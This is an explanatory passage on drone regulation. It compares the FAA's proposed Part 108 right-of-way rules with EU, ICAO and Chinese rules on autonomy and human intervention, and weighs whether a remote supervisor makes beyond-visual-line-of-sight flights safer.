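The most disputed part of the proposal concerns right of way. Today a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft except in four cases, which the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or another approved device.
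- The encounter is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter is over an area in the highest of five population-density categories.

Suppose a crop duster without ADS-B is spraying a field when a delivery drone approaches. Part 107 requires the drone to give way. The proposal would instead require the crop duster's pilot to give way, unless the aircraft had a working ADS-B transmitter, in which case the drone would still have to.

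The reason for the change is that a drone can avoid only aircraft it can detect. In AVweb's *Part 108's Implications for Drone and GA Safety*, a speaker named Ramsey says that radar and cameras have limited range and depend on the weather and time of day. Requiring every drone to carry them would add cost and weight. One drone company told GAO that the extra weight could make a collision more dangerous.

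Pilots of crewed aircraft also have difficulty detecting drones. Under the proposal, drones still could not broadcast ADS-B, so a pilot would have to spot them by eye. DLA Piper reports that pilots' groups called this a "one-way visibility gap". In the 2019 experiment, pilots who knew a drone might be there saw a hovering one on only 13.6% of passes. A balloon pilot who saw a drone could climb or descend but not steer, and a drone flying at 100 mph (45 m/s) covers a kilometre in 22 seconds.

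Several groups therefore want crewed aircraft to have priority everywhere. In *Part 108*, the helicopter industry group VAI also calls for every drone to carry equipment for avoiding crewed aircraft. NAAA, which represents agricultural pilots, says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions severely endanger low-flying aircraft. AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, complains that only drone representatives led the FAA advisory committee behind the idea.

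In 2022, that committee proposed that crewed aircraft without ADS-B should give way to drones. The FAA told GAO that this did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without the equipment, or of police and military aircraft that may fly with it switched off. Such aircraft might not be able to give way. The FAA's own proposal protects them in Class B and C airspace, during take-off and landing at airports and heliports, and over the most densely populated areas, but it has much the same weakness elsewhere.

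Neither rule prevents a collision if the aircraft that must give way cannot detect the other one. Priority still affects who is to blame and who has a reason to buy equipment. The proposal would push private pilots to buy transmitters, whereas the present rule pushes drone companies to buy better sensors. Since the companies are adding the traffic and profit from it, there is a fair case that they should pay more of the cost.

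### Making everyone visible

Many people on both sides would prefer all aircraft to broadcast their position. NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, supports this if small portable devices count, and DroneUp wants to require it for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet (150 m). The FAA considered requiring ADS-B at these heights but was concerned about the cost.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal mentioned right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days to ask about portable devices. Among other things, it asked whether a device should warn its user when it stops working. Without a warning, a pilot whose transmitter failed would not know that the aircraft had lost priority over drones and that the drones had stopped detecting it.

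The range of portable transmitters may also vary. GAO describes government tests in which the signal depended on where the device sat in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. If the position and the angle each halved the signal's power, only a quarter would remain, which would halve the range in open air. A drone that would normally detect the aircraft 4 km away would then detect it at 2 km.

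The US Department of Transportation is testing mobile networks as an alternative. Its programme can involve up to 2,000 private pilots using a phone app and 200 drones at a time, according to Mondaq's *From Bars To Blue Sky*. A waiver that lets the devices use certain frequencies in the air runs until October 2029, so some of the evidence may arrive well after the Part 108 rules.

GAO found a similar gap in the FAA's planning. The FAA wants drones and other aircraft to exchange information in both directions, which ADS-B does not allow, and expects the first parts of its future airspace system to be working by about 2035. But it had not set technical milestones or decided who would develop the technology. GAO recommended that it do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Part 108 might therefore reduce the human pilot's role several years before aircraft have a reliable way to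 exchange information about what they are doing.

The final rule may differ from the proposal. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026. By law, the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. While the review continued, operators needed waivers or exemptions.

### Europe's definition of autonomy

Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2019/947, an operation is autonomous if the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that follows a programmed route while its pilot can still redirect it is therefore automatic but not autonomous, however good its software is. Most of the deliveries planned under Part 108 would not be autonomous in the European sense, because a coordinator could order a drone to land.

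The regulation sorts flights by risk. In the "open" category, for low-risk flights that need no authorisation, the remote pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except during a lost link. This rules out autonomous flight. For lost links, a separate regulation on drone design, 2019/945, requires most classes of drone with a radio link to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the connection or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

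Autonomous flights are possible in the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk flights, and in the "certified" category, which covers the highest risks, such as carrying passengers. In the specific category, the operator normally names a remote pilot for each flight. If the flight is autonomous, the operator must instead ensure that a person or system carries out each of the pilot's tasks, including avoiding crewed aircraft. The operator remains responsible, but there may be no individual who can stop the flight.

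The regulation limits a pilot to one drone at a time in its two standard scenarios, which are sets of conditions under which operators can fly after submitting a simple declaration. For other flights in the specific category, the operator has to justify the number of drones per pilot to the national authority.

Operators usually make their case with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as a way to comply with the regulation. The operator uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to rate the risk to people on the ground, then rates the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two ratings together determine how much evidence the operator must provide about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

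SORA deals with loss of control by dividing the space around a flight into zones:

1. The drone normally stays within the planned flight area.
2. If it leaves that area, it enters a contingency zone, where the pilot or the software uses a procedure such as returning home to get it back.
3. If it leaves the contingency zone too, the operator treats it as out of control and uses an emergency procedure, which may be flight termination.
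4. Around all this is a buffer on the ground, where the drone should come down.

Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's height, so a drone flying at 60 m needs a 60 m buffer. If its motors stop while it is flying at 15 m/s, it lands about 52 m away, just inside the buffer. At 25 m/s it would land 87 m away, outside the buffer, so a faster drone needs a wider buffer or another way to descend. A winged drone that can glide may need a much wider buffer.

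The operator also has to show that the drone will stay within its permitted space. At the basic level, no fault likely to occur in service may make it leave that space. The requirements are stricter if the surrounding area is much riskier, for example if there is a crowded stadium nearby. An operator cannot easily meet these requirements by promising that the pilot will intervene, since the same fault may have broken the pilot's link to the drone. The Goodwood drone would probably have failed such a test because its kill switch and flight controller shared a relay.

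SORA also requires an emergency response plan that sets out who will warn air traffic control and call the emergency services when a drone is out of control. Staff can do these tasks without a link to the drone. At Lydd, the equivalent task was a radio call, which worked even though the ground station had stopped working.

Human reaction time matters more for avoiding other aircraft. Under SORA, a detect-and-avoid system should prevent between about a third and 90% of near collisions, depending on traffic. If a remote pilot makes the manoeuvre, the drone must respond within five seconds of the command at the lowest level and within three at the next. These limits don't include the time the pilot takes to notice the other aircraft and decide what to do.

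In November 2025, EASA also proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) on how companies should show that AI based on machine learning is trustworthy. EASA sorts such systems into three levels: those that assist a person, those that work in a team with a person, and those that largely act alone. The proposal covers the first two levels, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the requirements to particular fields of aviation. Software that flies a drone with nobody able to intervene would belong to the third level, for which the EU has the least developed rules.

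### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is more explicit about human control. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, and ignore or reverse its output. The overseer must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

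Article 14 also calls for a way to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The industrial standard ISO 13850 similarly requires designers to avoid new hazards when a machine stops, but the AI Act goes further by requiring the stop itself to achieve a safe state. Software that ranks job applications is easy to halt, but a fixed-wing drone has no safe halted state in the air. The "similar procedure" would therefore have to be a landing or a controlled descent, and someone would have to choose the place.

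However, Article 14 does not apply directly to most AI that flies a drone. The Act largely leaves products to the EU safety approval systems that already cover them, and it lists unmanned aircraft, their remote-control equipment and cars among these products. Article 108 instead amends EU aviation law to require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components.

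"Taking into account" is weaker than a duty to comply. The Commission could decide that a tested automatic landing protects people better than a stop button, and write the aviation rule accordingly. That flexibility is sensible given how differently aircraft stop, but it means a drone company cannot tell from Article 14 what it will have to build. AI on a drone can still be high-risk because of what it does. If the police fly a drone with facial recognition, for example, Article 14 may cover the recognition software even though it does not cover the autopilot.

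### ICAO and China

ICAO's standards keep a pilot in charge. They mainly concern large drones that cross borders and share airspace with airliners. These aircraft need an airworthiness certificate, their operator needs an operating certificate, and their remote pilots need licences. The main standards for such flights are in a new Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, which ICAO set to apply from 26 November 2026. Each country has to put the standards into its own law before they bind companies, and can notify ICAO that its rules differ.

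ICAO decided early on to leave autonomous aircraft for later. In its 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft, it defined them much as the EU does now, as aircraft that do not allow a pilot to intervene, and expected that only remotely piloted unmanned aircraft would join international air traffic in the foreseeable future. Although ICAO's rules are the strictest about having a pilot, they require an operator asking to fly a drone into another country to submit a plan for flying without one if the control link fails.

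China's Interim Regulations on unmanned aircraft, in force since January 2024, allow more shared control. Controllers of small, medium and large civil drones generally need a licence, but the regulations also recognise *distributed operation*, in which people at several sites each handle part of the work and no individual has to be able to operate the whole system. One person might watch the weather and another the batteries of a hundred drones. Operators need approval for such flights, and for flying drones in a swarm, even where a single small drone would need none. The application must include an emergency procedure.

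China's right-of-way rules are the opposite of the US proposal. Drones must give way to crewed aircraft and to unpowered ones such as gliders and balloons, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position. A drone flying alone must also give way to a swarm, which makes sense because one drone can move aside more easily than a whole group.

China has also gone further than most countries in allowing passengers to fly without a pilot on board. In March 2025, its aviation authority gave two companies certificates to operate the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft that flies automatically while staff supervise it from the ground. The passengers cannot fly it, so the ground crew and the automatic landing must together handle every emergency.

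### Does being able to intervene make flights safer?

People who want a human in control point out that designers cannot foresee everything. On Salisbury Plain, the drone's navigation failed in a way that also disabled its backup, and a person ended the flight before the drone reached a populated area. In Zurich, the person monitoring the drone could not see the vibrations that led the software to stop the motors, and had no chance to try a landing first.

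The opposing argument is mainly about time. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* argues that with thousands of drones in the air, a pilot would only delay the decision to avoid another aircraft. Earlier experiments support this. Amazon's drone typically detected other aircraft less than 20 seconds before their closest approach, and pilots with the best alerts took about eight seconds to send a command. That leaves at most 12 seconds, and a drone descending at 3 m/s needs ten seconds to move 30 m. If a pilot had to deal with two drones one after the other, the second would have at most four seconds, enough to descend only 12 m.

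A person cannot intervene when the link is lost, which often happens when the drone most needs help. Some invented numbers show how this affects the value of having a person ready. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 serious faults, and the automatic response deals safely with 950 of them. In the other 50, the drone will crash unless a person steps in. The link still works in 30 of these, and in 15 of those the person responds correctly and in time to prevent a crash. But the person also overrides the automation needlessly in 20 of the 950 safe cases, and 10 of those overrides end in a crash.

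Crashes with a person = 50 − 15 + 10 = 45

The person has prevented five crashes overall. If needless overrides were twice as common, there would be 55 crashes, five more than with no person. Better training, clearer displays and a more reliable link would improve the result. Better automation would leave the person fewer crashes to prevent and make each needless override more harmful. Nobody has published good figures for a real fleet, so either side could be right about a particular operation.

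The answer also depends on the person's task. Avoiding another aircraft takes seconds, and onboard software can do it without a communications link. Deciding to ground a fleet because of a storm, warning a controller or choosing between two airports can take minutes and may require information the drone does not have. A rule that only requires a person to be "able to intervene" does not separate these tasks, so a company could comply by giving one employee a stop button for fifty drones.

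Before approving a ratio of drones to people, regulators could instead test how much the supervisor contributes. They could cut the link to part of a simulated fleet without warning, give the supervisor several other alerts at the same moment, and count how many flights end safely. They could then repeat the test with nobody at the desk. If the results were much the same, regulators would know that the supervisor added little in those emergencies and that the flights depended on the software.
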